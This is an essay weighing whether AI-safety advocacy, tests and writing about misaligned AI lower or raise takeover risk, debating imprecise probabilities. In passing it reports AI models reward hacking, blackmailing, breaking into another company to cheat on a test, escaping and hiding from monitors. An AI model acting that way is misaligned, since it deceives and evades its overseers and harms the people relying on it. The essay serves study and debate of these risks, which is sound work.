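In 2026 an essayist argued on an online forum that people should judge safety work by how companies change their own spending in response. A company has commercial reasons to do some safety work, which protects its brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation. It will keep paying for this work until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If outsiders do some of the work for free, the company can spend the money it saves on capabilities.

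The essay also argues that visible incidents frighten companies, governments and the public into putting more effort into safety. That effort leads to fewer incidents, so people relax and the effort falls again. Work that prevents small incidents may therefore have little lasting effect on safety. It may even do harm if a larger public scare would have led to a treaty before AI systems could take over.

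To see how much depends on the size of the response, suppose that outside work would lower the risk by an amount *w* if nobody reacted, and that companies react in a way that undoes a share *k* of it. Then:

- actual fall in risk = (1 − *k*) × *w*

If *k* is one half, the work does half as much good as it seems to. If *k* is 1, it has no net effect, and it does harm only if *k* is above 1. For example, a test might lower the danger of each release by 20%. If the developer felt safer and made 25% more releases of the same kind, the total risk would stay about the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). A larger increase would make the test harmful.

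Nobody has measured *k* for AI companies. The essayist says that companies had much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety after the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI did bring in outside reviewers. But this is evidence only that incidents increase safety effort. There is no comparable example of a company cutting its safety work because outsiders did more or because incidents became rarer.

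The argument also supports some campaigns more than others. If a company would have bought the test anyway, persuading it to do so achieves very little. A law requiring the test changes what every company has to do. The essayist recommends funding policy advocacy for roughly this reason, while accepting that companies would lobby harder in response. The essayist is less sure about tests of misalignment. They can raise awareness of the danger, but a company that quietly catches a problem early may also prevent the incident that would have made governments act.

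### A benchmark that fell in eight months

A test can also give developers a target. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player must work out, intended to measure progress in reasoning. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the puzzles, while leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

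The same scores could have appeared even if the test had not sped up progress. Models were improving quickly at many other things. Singer and colleagues describe striking advances in mathematics and coding over the same year, and the trend in Bova's simulation comes from data collected before ARC-AGI-3 existed. The designers had also picked puzzles that models were bad at, so the scores had little room to fall.

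The percentage scale also exaggerates the jump. Going from 1% to 70.3% multiplies the odds of success by about 234. If the odds had grown at the same rate over the previous eight months, the success rate would have risen from about 0.004% to 1%, which would have looked like no progress.

Training aimed at the test might explain part of the rise, and researchers could check by giving the models similar unpublished puzzles. If the models scored much lower on those, developers had probably trained them for the test. That still wouldn't show faster progress in general, because we wouldn't know what the same researchers would have worked on if ARC-AGI-3 had not existed. The advocate's test of hiding has the same problem, but a developer trying to build a useful product has less reason to want a high score on it.

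### Did warnings about AI help create the AI companies?

Some people think the most important effect of early AI safety advocacy was to create the companies now racing to build advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been warning about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and others founded OpenAI later that year. In 2021 former OpenAI employees worried about safety founded Anthropic.

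Altman wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AI. He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman took part in that decision, but he was also needling a critic of his company. Some evaluators of advocacy groups give most weight to well-informed people who have a reason to play down the group's role, and Altman had no such reason in 2023. His 2015 email is better evidence because he wrote it privately at the time of the decision.

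I am fairly convinced that worries about AI influenced who founded these companies and when. It is much harder to say what would have happened without those worries. Google had its own deep learning team by 2011, and the success of neural networks at recognising images in 2012 would have attracted money and talent anyway. The race might have started a few years later, or at the same time under people who cared less about safety.

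Someone could be certain that the early warnings helped to create OpenAI and still be unsure whether they raised takeover risk. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but leaders who take the danger seriously may be more willing to test models and hold them back.

### Does writing about misaligned AI make AI misaligned?

The other disputed effect of advocacy is that writing about AI takeover could make one slightly more likely. Language models learn from text that includes stories, articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model might learn from them that this is how an AI behaves. Researchers can run experiments on this effect, which is unusual for an effect of advocacy.

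In an early experiment, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on made-up documents about Claude and reward hacking (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, 2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing what the user wants. One set of documents described a Claude that often cheats and the other described a Claude that never does, but neither contained examples of cheating. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic further training then removed most of the effect, including nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour.

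Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus made-up documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good action and a bad one in thousands of scenarios, some matching the made-up documents and others new. The table gives the share of bad choices.

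| Training text | Matching scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of AI behaving well had by far the largest effect. Adding examples of AI behaving badly made the model only slightly worse, and only in scenarios like those in the documents. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so a difference of six points might be partly due to chance. After all four models received the same further training, the one trained on extra stories about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. However, when they added such stories only near the end of the first stage of training, some of the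 harm lasted.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, on the same documents. The expected effect appeared on questions similar to the documents but faded on more realistic tests. When the model acted as an agent, reading good stories, bad stories or neither made no significant difference. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had read the bad stories did better than the one that had read the good ones. The researchers have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that reading about misalignment of any kind makes the subject more noticeable to a model and helps it learn good behaviour later.

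Anthropic has said publicly that it believes Claude's blackmail originally came from stories of evil AI, as Euronews (2026) reports. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this. Training on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This training helped, but the blackmail might still have come from something else in the training text, such as the many stories in which people resort to blackmail.

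Some evidence also suggests that early training affects how far later damage spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used small models and artificial tasks, each with an approved and an unapproved version. Researchers taught the models the approved versions, then retrained them on the unapproved version of one task. For the hardest task, the ratio of the change in other tasks to the change in the retrained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 when the models had seen more unapproved data at the start. Nobody has repeated this with ordinary language, because it would cost too much.

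These findings concern large amounts of text, and one writer contributes very little. Tice and colleagues' filter replaced about 46 billion tokens. An advocate who publishes 100,000 words adds about 130,000 tokens, or one part in 350,000. If every token contributed equally to the 14-point gap between the ordinary and filtered models, the advocate's text would cause about four extra bad choices in 10 million. This is a rough estimate of the scale, because the true effect may not be proportional and the filter removed science fiction and news as well as safety research.

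*consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about Hu and colleagues' experiment, advises people to limit public discussion of dangers that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic, and to share the rest. This seems sensible where a text might give a model a new idea. The experiments are weak evidence against writing about takeover in general, since the harm was small and sometimes turned into a benefit. Safety writing can also help. Tice and colleagues built their scenarios from it, and the documents based on those scenarios cut bad choices from 45% to 9%.

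Forecasters can try to predict these effects before anyone trains the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) assembled more than 5,000 questions about whether training on a given dataset would make a model misbehave in a given way. Leading AI models did poorly when simply asked these questions, but the paper's own method did well above chance. People can check forecasts of this one step between a text and an AI takeover, but they can't check forecasts of the later steps, from a slightly worse model to the takeover itself, in the same way.

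### What case histories can show about the sign

Histories of advocacy often don show whether the advocates made a difference, even when they got what they asked for. In late 2023, a health group was pressing the World Health Organization to approve a malaria vaccine sooner. The group expected approval in January at the earliest, but it came a few days before Christmas. The group still could not tell whether its campaign had helped, even though it had only one decision to explain and could ask the people who made it. To show an effect on the risk of AI takeover, an advocate would need to trace a much longer chain of causes to an event that may never happen.

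Counting successes and failures does not solve this. Suppose someone found ten campaigns that had made a difference and correctly judged that seven had done good. If the campaigns were independent and typical, the 95% confidence interval for *q*, the chance that a decisive campaign does good, would run from about 35% to 93%. Because that range includes one half, even this unrealistically good record would not show whether a decisive campaign is more likely to do good than harm. Recorded cases are also unlikely to be typical. Companies seldom announce that a test made them delay a product, and nobody may notice if a test taught a model to hide. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in get a lot of attention, whether their effects were good or bad.

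Case histories are more useful for checking the reasons behind an estimate of *q*. After Anthropic's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an advocate who assumed that a better test score always means a safer model would have to reconsider. Tice and colleagues' results would require the same of a critic who assumed that any public writing about misaligned AI makes models worse. Both surprises came from experiments with a comparison group, and each concerned a single step that researchers could repeat. It is harder to say whether a few such surprises should make people expect more, because nobody has listed the cases where the obvious guess about direction was right.

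## Whether a best guess about the sign means anything

After weighing all this evidence, an advocate can still give a figure for *q*, the chance that a decisive campaign changes the outcome for the better. A figure of 60% implies that *p* is larger than *c*, so expected value favours the campaign. DiGiovanni thinks the advocate has no good reason to believe 60% rather than 45%, and therefore no good reason to believe that the campaign lowers the risk.

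### Why the belief might be a range

DiGiovanni's argument begins with unawareness. Some consequences have not occurred to the advocate. A campaigner who listed the possible effects of a new test in 2023 could easily have left out a model breaking into another company to cheat on the test, as OpenAI's models did in 2026. The advocate knows of others only in outline. "The developer becomes complacent" could mean that the developer skips one review or that it lets a model run its own training, and these carry very different risks of takeover.

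The advocate also has to weigh the consequences they have thought of. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) describes someone who has thought for a long time about whether pausing AI development would lower the risk of catastrophe. This person doesn't find either side stronger, but doesn't find them equally strong either. If forced to guess, they would say that a pause lowers the risk, but the guess feels arbitrary.

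Someone campaigning for the evaluation could be in the same position. The test might stop a dangerous release, or a clean result might make one look safe. Developers might train models on similar tasks, and the campaign might draw evaluators away from a better test. No rule determines how much weight each consideration deserves, so an advocate could arrive at 70% for *q* by dwelling on the stopped release, or 40% by dwelling on the dangers.

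DiGiovanni would therefore represent the belief with an imprecise probability, a set of probabilities with none singled out, here every value from 40% to 70%. With the earlier guess of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for *a*, the chance that the campaign is decisive, *p* − *c* ranges from −3 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁸. With eight billion lives at stake, the campaign's expected effect ranges from 240 additional deaths to 480 lives saved. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, DiGiovanni would have the advocate suspend judgment about whether the campaign reduces the risk.

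In DiGiovanni's set, the figures in this range are neither ranked by likelihood nor treated as equally likely. This differs from a margin of error around a true value, where people usually think the middle is more likely than the ends. The range also isn't a prediction of where the advocate would settle after more thought.

If the advocate's set had to include every probability that the evidence doesn't rule out, most ranges would run from nearly zero to nearly 100%. In *AMA*, a public question session in July 2026, DiGiovanni gave a narrower standard, advising people to set probabilities in much the usual way and to include several only where choosing one seems arbitrary.

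A participant asked DiGiovanni about a coin drawn from an urn in which every biased coin has a counterpart with the opposite bias. He agreed that the chance of heads is exactly one half, even though nobody knows which coin was drawn. So missing information does not always call for a range of probabilities. He thinks it does when people have different reasons on each side and can't weigh them exactly.

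DiGiovanni admits that the ends of the range are arbitrary too, but replies that a range with rough ends is still less arbitrary than a single number. This defence is weaker when the question is only about the sign, because the answer then depends on whether the lower end is below 50%. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, objects that people have very poor insight into what their own sets of probabilities contain. An advocate who can't tell whether the lower end is 40% or 51% can't tell whether to suspend judgment. A single estimate close to 50% is also fragile, but it depends less on the most extreme figure the advocate takes seriously.

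### One more endorsement

Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. DiGiovanni tells them apart by mild sweetening, a test that makes one option slightly better and checks whether that creates a preference for it.

Suppose a respected testing organisation endorses the evaluation. The advocate considers this weak evidence, 1.02 times as likely if a decisive campaign would do good as if it would do harm. An advocate who had put *q* at 50% should now put it at about 50.5% and, leaving costs aside, prefer to campaign. An advocate whose range was 40% to 70% now has a range of about 40.5% to 70.4%. Every probability in the range has risen, but the range still includes values on both sides of 50%, so it still includes both signs.

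The whole range would rise above one half only if new evidence favoured the campaign by a factor of more than 1.5. About 21 independent endorsements of the same strength would be enough. Strong enough evidence can therefore end suspended judgment, but minor discoveries won't. An advocate who researches only the easy parts of the question may learn a lot without getting closer to an answer.

DiGiovanni gives the example of an open letter for an AI pause whose signatures grow from nearly 34,000 to 40,000. One entrant in the 2026 competition replied that if the number grew faster than expected, someone who was undecided should now lean slightly towards a pause. The critic thinks the extra signatures seem to make no difference only because a little more thought about the question would move the estimate further than they do. Both accounts fit how people react, so the example can't show which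 is right. DiGiovanni says he meant the example only to illustrate suspended judgment. His argument for suspending judgment depends on the claim that any exact figure would be arbitrary.

### Known mechanisms and a record of success

DiGiovanni still wants people to make judgments in some cases. He trusts a sandwich, for example, because people know the mechanisms and have a record of success in similar cases. The advocate meets these two conditions better for some steps than for others.

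| Step | Is the mechanism understood? | Are there similar cases? |
|---|---|---|
| A company adopts the test | Largely: law, publicity and commercial interest | Many since 2023 |
| A bad result changes a release | Partly | A few |
| Training on the test produces false reassurance | Partly, from experiments | A few, with comparison groups |
| The changed release prevents or causes a takeover | Poorly | None |

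The last step is the most troubling. It might happen within a few years, but DiGiovanni thinks the difficulty of forecasting depends less on how many years pass than on how many unfamiliar ways events could unfold. If AI speeds up technological change enough, he argues, forecasting the next decade could be as hard as forecasting the twentieth century was in 1900.

On the other hand, many of the unfamiliar things he lists, such as how civilisations elsewhere in the universe behave, do not affect *p* − *c*. A participant in the question session conceded that the danger from things nobody has thought of might sometimes be small enough to ignore over the next 10 to 50 years, even if it overwhelms any judgment about the far future.

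Even without past takeovers to study, we can say something about the direction of the last step. If a company holds back a model that is good at hiding, that model is less likely to take over, for reasons anyone can understand. But a less careful developer might then take the lead. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest here, because the advocate knows about this danger only in general terms and can't say how often it would outweigh the direct benefit.

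### Past reversals

DiGiovanni also argues from past mistakes. Many people who cared about animals thought that persuading others to eat less beef was clearly good, until they considered that people might eat chicken instead, which would mean killing many more animals for the same amount of meat. Altruists in the Middle Ages might have spread Christianity by force, without suspecting how much more science would matter. Early warnings about AI may have helped to start the companies now racing to build it. DiGiovanni infers that if new considerations have reversed so many verdicts, other such considerations probably remain undiscovered.

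In the *AMA*, one participant doubted that these were cases of unawareness. In 2011, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the term "attention hazard" for the danger of drawing attention to something harmful. By 2015, someone had told the participant that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, was doing net harm for this reason. The participant argued that people knew about the risk but misjudged its size. The participant also thought that debates about how to do the most good had mostly become more precise since 2016, without large and unexpected changes of direction.

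DiGiovanni replied that people had been only vaguely aware of these risks, and had arguably given them too little weight because they had not pictured the specific ways things could go wrong. This is plausible, but it makes the evidence less distinctive, because if vague awareness counts as unawareness, many ordinary misjudgments are also examples of it, including ones that forecasters make about elections.

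The induction from past reversals also has a limit. Suppose that *n* important considerations remain undiscovered and that each independently reverses the apparent sign with probability *f*. Then:

- chance that the present sign is right = ½ + ½ × (1 − 2*f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 10% and five considerations remain, the chance is 66%. If 20 remain, it is 50.6%. The chance approaches 50% as the number of remaining considerations grows, but it can't fall below 50% unless *f* is above 50%. A history of reversals is therefore a reason to expect less from the campaign, but it doesn't by itself justify a *q* below 50%. To go that low, the advocate needs some reason to suspect that the next consideration is more likely to overturn the verdict than to leave it unchanged. One possible reason is that people who plan a campaign think of its benefits first.

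For the evaluation, the training experiments produced surprises in both directions. A good test score gave false reassurance, and stories of misaligned AI occasionally had benefits. These cases don't suggest that *f* is above one half, but there are far too few of them to measure it.

### Do quick guesses beat chance?

Lewis defends single probabilities by pointing to how well people forecast things they know little about. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of most of the 27 countries, but a day after the question opened he answered 10%, mostly because such referendums are rare. No country scheduled one. Someone with a range of 2% to 60% could not have said whether it was better to bet against a referendum at even odds or not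 to bet.

Lewis's average Brier score was about 0.23 on questions about elections, legislation, property prices and other subjects. The median forecaster scored about 0.32 on the same questions. He uses a version of the score in which always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5, so both did much better than chance.

Lewis argues that forecasting the effects of an action is similar to forecasting political events. Both require reasoning through long, interacting chains of uncertain inferences, and both risk missing something important. When the press reports that a White House chief of staff is in trouble, forecasters have no rule for deciding whether to raise the chance of dismissal from 10% to 11% or to 67%. They choose a number anyway, and their numbers tend to be informative. Lewis concludes that the hardest questions about consequences differ from political ones only in degree.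 If guesses tend even slightly towards the truth, someone who follows them will do better than someone who withholds judgment.

Always answering 50% is easy to beat, though. If a fifth of the events happened, someone who answered 10% every time would score 0.34 without knowing anything about the individual events. Lewis's referendum forecast relied on this kind of default answer, and *q* has none. Otis's policy comparisons support Lewis better, because neither policy in a pair was the default answer and individuals still picked the more effective one 65% of the time.

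#### Transfer

DiGiovanni accepts that forecasters do better than chance on political questions. But to apply their record to the campaign, the advocate needs a belief about how well that skill transfers. DiGiovanni thinks this belief should also be very imprecise, because nobody has tested forecasters on questions like those the campaign raises. In the question session, he said that even if AI made people much better calibrated over several years, he would see no reason to expect enough of the skill to transfer.

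One critic pointed out that the lack of a direct test can't be enough reason to distrust forecasters. Nobody can test them on the events of 2027 before 2027, yet their earlier success is still evidence that they will do well. DiGiovanni therefore has to show that the two kinds of question differ in a way that matters, and he does this by appealing to unfamiliar mechanisms.

*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* gives three conditions under which near-term skill would be a good guide to distant events. Forecasters must be well calibrated on near-term questions, people must understand why the forecasters' methods work, and similar causes must drive distant events. The best forecasters meet the first condition, but researchers know much less about why they succeed. The third condition holds reasonably well for a company's decision to adopt a test or delay a release, but perhaps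 not for what a powerful AI system does next. DiGiovanni's answer is therefore strong against an estimate of *p* as a whole, but weaker against an estimate of *q* to the extent that *q* depends on how companies react.

DiGiovanni also cites superforecasters' enormous disagreements about AI risk as evidence that their intuitions are imprecise. Those disagreements are mainly about the background risk *b*. The two groups in the 2023 exercise still agreed that new regulation would be associated with lower risk.

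His more serious doubt is whether intuition about these questions is better than chance. People are systematically overconfident about the stock market, for instance. The doubt can be justified even though someone whose guesses were reliably wrong could reverse them. For example, an advocate who approves of every campaign they consider is right only 45% of the time if 55% of decisive campaigns do harm. Ruling this out takes some evidence that most such campaigns do good, or that the advocate can tell good ones from bad. An advocate who has rejected several campaigns after looking into them has a better claim to that ability than one who has never rejected any.

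#### Compounding imprecision and decimal places

DiGiovanni also warned in the footnote that mild imprecision in many beliefs adds up. Whether this makes the sign unclear depends on how the beliefs combine. Suppose the campaign's effect passes through five steps, and each step has a 70% to 90% chance of keeping the effect's direction and otherwise reverses it. The formula used for undiscovered considerations then gives a *q* between 50.5% and 66%. The expected benefit could vary by a factor of 32, but it is positive across the whole range.

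Adding up separate routes, however, can leave the sign unclear. If the helpful routes lower the risk by two to six units and the harmful ones raise it by one to three, the net effect is anywhere from one unit of harm to five of benefit. The campaign has several routes to each outcome, so DiGiovanni is right that compounding can make the sign unclear. This happens only if the harm could plausibly exceed the benefit, or if the direction of some step is in doubt.

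DiGiovanni knows of no evidence that superforecasters benefit from arbitrarily many decimal places. He adds that when events are rare, errors in the third decimal place or beyond can easily drown out the signal. The tournament data support him on *p* and *c*, since even superforecasters could distinguish only about 11 levels of probability on the full scale. His point would be decisive against an estimate of 50.1% for *q*, but it has little force against an estimate of 60%, which differs from one half in the first decimal place.

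### Weighting the range

A natural compromise is to keep the range of probabilities but give some of them more weight. Lewis thinks people nearly always have some sense of which probabilities are more reasonable. Someone who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow could be 5% or 70% usually finds one of these more believable. Without weights, a single probability in the range can prevent us from ranking two options, even if one option is better on every other probability.

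DiGiovanni replies that the weights would be as arbitrary as the single number they are meant to justify. If the advocate can't say whether *q* is 45% or 65%, they would also need to defend giving 65% twice as much weight as 45%. He accepts that an intuition is evidence and can shift the whole range, but not that it always narrows the range to a single number.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem. DiGiovanni is clearly right that "treat them all equally" isn't a neutral instruction, because the answer depends on how the advocate describes the range. If *q* is between 20% and 70%, the midpoint is 45%, which counts against the campaign. The same range expressed as odds runs from 0.25 to about 2.33, and its midpoint is about 1.29, which corresponds to a *q* of 56% and favours the campaign.

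Lewis has a strong reply about learning from evidence. If someone's starting beliefs about an unfamiliar coin include every possible probability of heads, no number of tosses will narrow the range, because for any probability, some starting belief is firm enough to still give it after the tosses. Suppose an advocate could observe 100 decisive campaigns and found that 70 had done good. A starting belief as firm as one based on one good campaign and 99 bad ones would still give only a 36% chance that the next would do good. If no starting belief carried more weight than ten imagined campaigns, every figure in the range would be at least 64%.

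So the set can respond to evidence if the advocate excludes very stubborn beliefs. Lewis objects that excluding them for this reason looks ad hoc. DiGiovanni's standard from the question session would exclude many of them, because few people would choose such a stubborn belief even if they had to pick a single belief. It is still hard to say where stubbornness becomes unreasonable, and the advocate will see far less evidence than 100 decisive campaigns would provide.

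### Acting as if the number were exact

Some critics accept that nobody has perfectly precise beliefs but recommend acting as if they did. Lewis is mainly interested in this practical claim, that people make better decisions when they commit to a best guess. DiGiovanni replies in *Cluelessness* that "better" must mean better by some standard. If that standard is expected value under a single set of probabilities, the argument assumes what Lewis is trying to prove.

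This answer is stronger for takeover than for politics. Anyone can count the winning bets in a tournament without first agreeing on a theory of belief, but nobody can do that for *p* and *c*. *The Learning Trap*, another competition entry, compares simulated agents that use precise beliefs with ones that use imprecise beliefs. A simulation can show how each approach performs on a chosen set of problems, but someone still has to decide how closely those problems resemble the real one, an objection DiGiovanni had already raised to tests of this kind.

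Another entrant argued that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it, and people updated their beliefs sensibly before anyone wrote down Bayes' theorem. The entrant also argued that unawareness affects every decision. Nobody can list all the ways a sandwich might kill them, and if people may still trust their judgment about what to eat, they may also trust it about AI policy, though with less confidence.

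DiGiovanni has since clarified that he doesn't demand a formal justification. He calls a comparison arbitrary if the advocate has no more reason on balance for one verdict than for another. He also says that lunch and AI policy differ in degree, because only large gaps in knowledge undermine the comparison.

The example of mathematicians supports him more than the entrant allowed. Their hunches are good partly because they have seen many conjectures proved or refuted, and the advocate has no such record. But the entrant is right that people may know more than they can explain. An advocate who has spent years watching companies respond to bad test results may have a well-founded sense of what the next company will do.

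### Would the argument rule out learning?

If nobody can say whether any action does more good than harm overall, nobody can say whether research does either. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, posted in August 2026, calls this one of the most absurd-looking implications of DiGiovanni's view. Learning helps people achieve their goals in nearly every field, so it would be strange if it did not help someone whose goal is to do good impartially.

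DiGiovanni accepts the implication. He argues that time spent on research has side effects, such as changing which projects a person later finds interesting, and that the person might end up attempting something worse. He thinks these worries seem like nitpicking only because people give too much weight to the consequences they intend.

According to the post, the issue is less simple than it first appears, because people with imprecise beliefs may sometimes pay to avoid free information. New evidence can widen a range, which is called dilation. Suppose an advocate tosses a fair coin without looking, and has a range of 40% to 70% for whether a decisive campaign would do good. An all-knowing adviser then says either that the coin landed heads if and only if the campaign would do good, or that it landed heads if and only if the campaign would not. In the first case, the advocate's chance of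 heads becomes 40% to 70%, and in the second, 30% to 60%. Either way, an exact 50% has become a wide range, and the advocate might have preferred not to hear the answer before betting on the coin.

Few real discoveries are like the adviser's answer. When an advocate asks whether companies have become less careful after passing similar tests, the answer is direct evidence about *q*. Research also seems much less likely to cause a takeover than to improve a later decision about the campaign. If DiGiovanni's method can't support even that comparison, the ranges are probably too wide. He could reply that the comparison fails only for the total good of the universe, not for takeover, but that would weaken his claim that unawareness is also severe for events as near as the arrival of advanced AI.

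*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares the whole argument to radical scepticism. No proof would satisfy someone who doubts that the external world exists, and people who waited for such a proof would have almost no beliefs. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni answers that people can't directly perceive that an action has the best total consequences. They have to weigh the consequences, so their confidence in the total can't be better founded than the weighing. This is a good reply to someone who finds it obvious that the campaign is good, but it doesn't show that a modest, revisable estimate of *q* is unreasonable.

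### What could push *q* away from one half

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall doesn't make them cancel out exactly. Many people assume they do cancel out, which would leave the known effects to decide the sign. Each discovery also changes what an advocate should expect from the effects still unknown. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, an advocate has reason to expect more accidents during tests, and perhaps more useful warnings from them too. These two changes are unlikely to be exactly equal.

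*I can't conveniently assume good and bad unknown unknowns 'cancel out'* gives a different reason to trust the known effects. If the considerations people have found are a random sample of all that exist, the undiscovered ones will tend to point the same way. Finding that seven out of ten considerations are helpful would then be evidence that most of the others are too. According to the essay, this inference will often be wrong, in some cases nearly half the time. It would still move *q* away from one half.

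Whether that push is trustworthy depends on how the advocate found the ten considerations. DiGiovanni thinks people discover hypotheses through their interests, friends and reading, and that nobody knows which way this biases them overall. Someone planning a campaign is more likely to be biased towards noticing helpful effects. If the advocate notices helpful considerations *r* times as easily as harmful ones, the real ratio of helpful to harmful considerations is 7/3 divided by *r*. Helpful considerations are then the majority only if *r* is below about 2.3.

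An advocate can get a rough estimate of *r* by asking other people to make their own lists. Suppose the advocate has listed seven helpful considerations and three harmful ones. A critic, working independently, lists six harmful considerations, including two of the advocate's three. If the critic found the same share of all harmful considerations, the total is about nine. A supporter then lists eight helpful considerations, including six of the advocate's seven, which suggests a total of about nine by the same reasoning. The estimated totals are about equal, although the advocate's own list had seven helpful considerations and only three harmful ones.

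The method treats every consideration as equally important and misses any that nobody in the group would think of. It can still show that an estimate of *q* mainly reflects where the advocate looked for considerations.

The best reason to put *q* above one half is that most developers don't want to lose control of their own models, and counting considerations also leaves this out. When a test result is bad, developers have a motive to respond carefully and correct mistakes they notice. The harmful routes mostly depend on developers misreading the result or training on the test without seeing the danger. Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI paused an escaped model, which is consistent with this motive, although both companies also had commercial reasons.

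DiGiovanni would warn against favouring the intended effect, and competition gives some reason to take the warning seriously. A careful developer can fall behind a careless one, and a company that feels safer can take more risks. An advocate who thinks these reactions usually undo only part of the benefit has reason to put the whole range for *q* above one half. If the advocate thinks the reactions could plausibly outweigh the benefit, the range should extend below one half, even if the advocate gives 60% as a best guess.

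## How an advocate can choose

An advocate who can't rule out either sign still has to decide how to spend the year. Suppose there are three campaigns to choose from:

- a public benchmark, which is a published set of tasks measuring how well a model can hide from its monitors
- a confidential test before each release, with a rule that stops the release of any model scoring above a fixed level
- mandatory incident reporting, under which developers must tell a regulator whenever a model evades or deceives its monitors

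The benchmark would give everyone evidence of the danger, but it would also give developers tasks to train on. The confidential test could stop a dangerous release directly. However, passing it might make a developer overconfident, and stopping a release might let a less careful rival take the lead. Incident reporting would not stop anything by itself, but it could do harm in fewer ways.

The table gives invented ranges for the prevention probability *p* and the causation probability *c*, in billionths, with the best guess in brackets.

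| Campaign | *p* | *c* | *p* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 10 to 100 (40) | 10 to 150 (50) | −140 to +90 (−10) |
| Confidential test | 50 to 300 (150) | 20 to 150 (70) | −100 to +280 (+80) |
| Incident reporting | 20 to 60 (40) | 5 to 15 (10) | +5 to +55 (+30) |

As before, lowering the risk by one billionth saves eight lives in expectation. Each campaign costs $80,000, so it has to lower the risk by two billionths to match the 16 lives that the same money would save if donated to the best charities. The ranges in the last column allow every combination of *p* and *c*. They would be narrower if the errors in the two were linked, as they probably are in part.

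### Following the best guess

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. On the best guesses, the confidential test would save 640 lives in expectation, incident reporting 240 and the donation 16, while the benchmark would lead to 80 more deaths. An advocate who maximises expected value would therefore campaign for the test.

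The philosopher John Broome recommends this approach for climate policy. He accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but his advice is to keep using expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes the main worry about this advice. A policy that has the highest expected value on someone's best guess may be disastrous on other probabilities that the evidence also allows. For example, at the bottom of its range, the test has an expected loss of 800 lives.

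In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want everyone to consistently choose the option with the highest expected value, because they would prefer the results over a long series of decisions. This argument works well when good and bad luck even out over the series. But the test campaign has only a 220-in-a-billion chance of being decisive, so it would take about three million such campaigns to have an even chance that at least one was decisive. The argument therefore applies only if the advocate cares about a series far longer than any one person's career.

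### Maximality and other moral reasons

Under maximality, the advocate may choose any option unless another has higher expected value under every probability in the set. Incident reporting lowers the risk by at least five billionths, so it beats both the donation and doing nothing. None of the three campaigns beats another, because their ranges overlap. The advocate may therefore choose any of them, including the benchmark, even though the best guess is that it does harm.

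*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) argues that maximality is the natural rule for someone who judges options only by their consequences, because such a person has no reason to forbid an option unless another is better. DiGiovanni, a co-author, would probably reject the narrow range for incident reporting, though, because it leaves little room for harms that nobody has thought of. Raising the top of the range for *c* from 15 to 21 billionths would make doing nothing permissible as well.

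Mogensen and Thorstad object that maximality gives single probabilities too much influence. They borrow an analogy from other philosophers in which each probability in the set is a committee member. One member who favours the benchmark can block the case against it, however many others disagree.

One entrant in the 2026 competition proposed comparing options by the midpoints of their ranges instead, which would favour the test at +90 over incident reporting at +30. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the complaint about maximality. But once he allows for unawareness, he sees no reason to think the top of a range is further from zero than the bottom, so the midpoint has no clear sign.

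When maximality permits several options, the advocate can choose between them on other moral grounds. An advocate averse to causing harm could use the rule that Watson and Beckers discuss, which requires *p* to be more than three times *c* when λ is 2. On the best guesses, only incident reporting meets this requirement, because *p* is four times *c* for reporting but only about twice *c* for the test. Honesty and compassion might also be reasons to choose reporting, since it would expose models that are already deceiving people.

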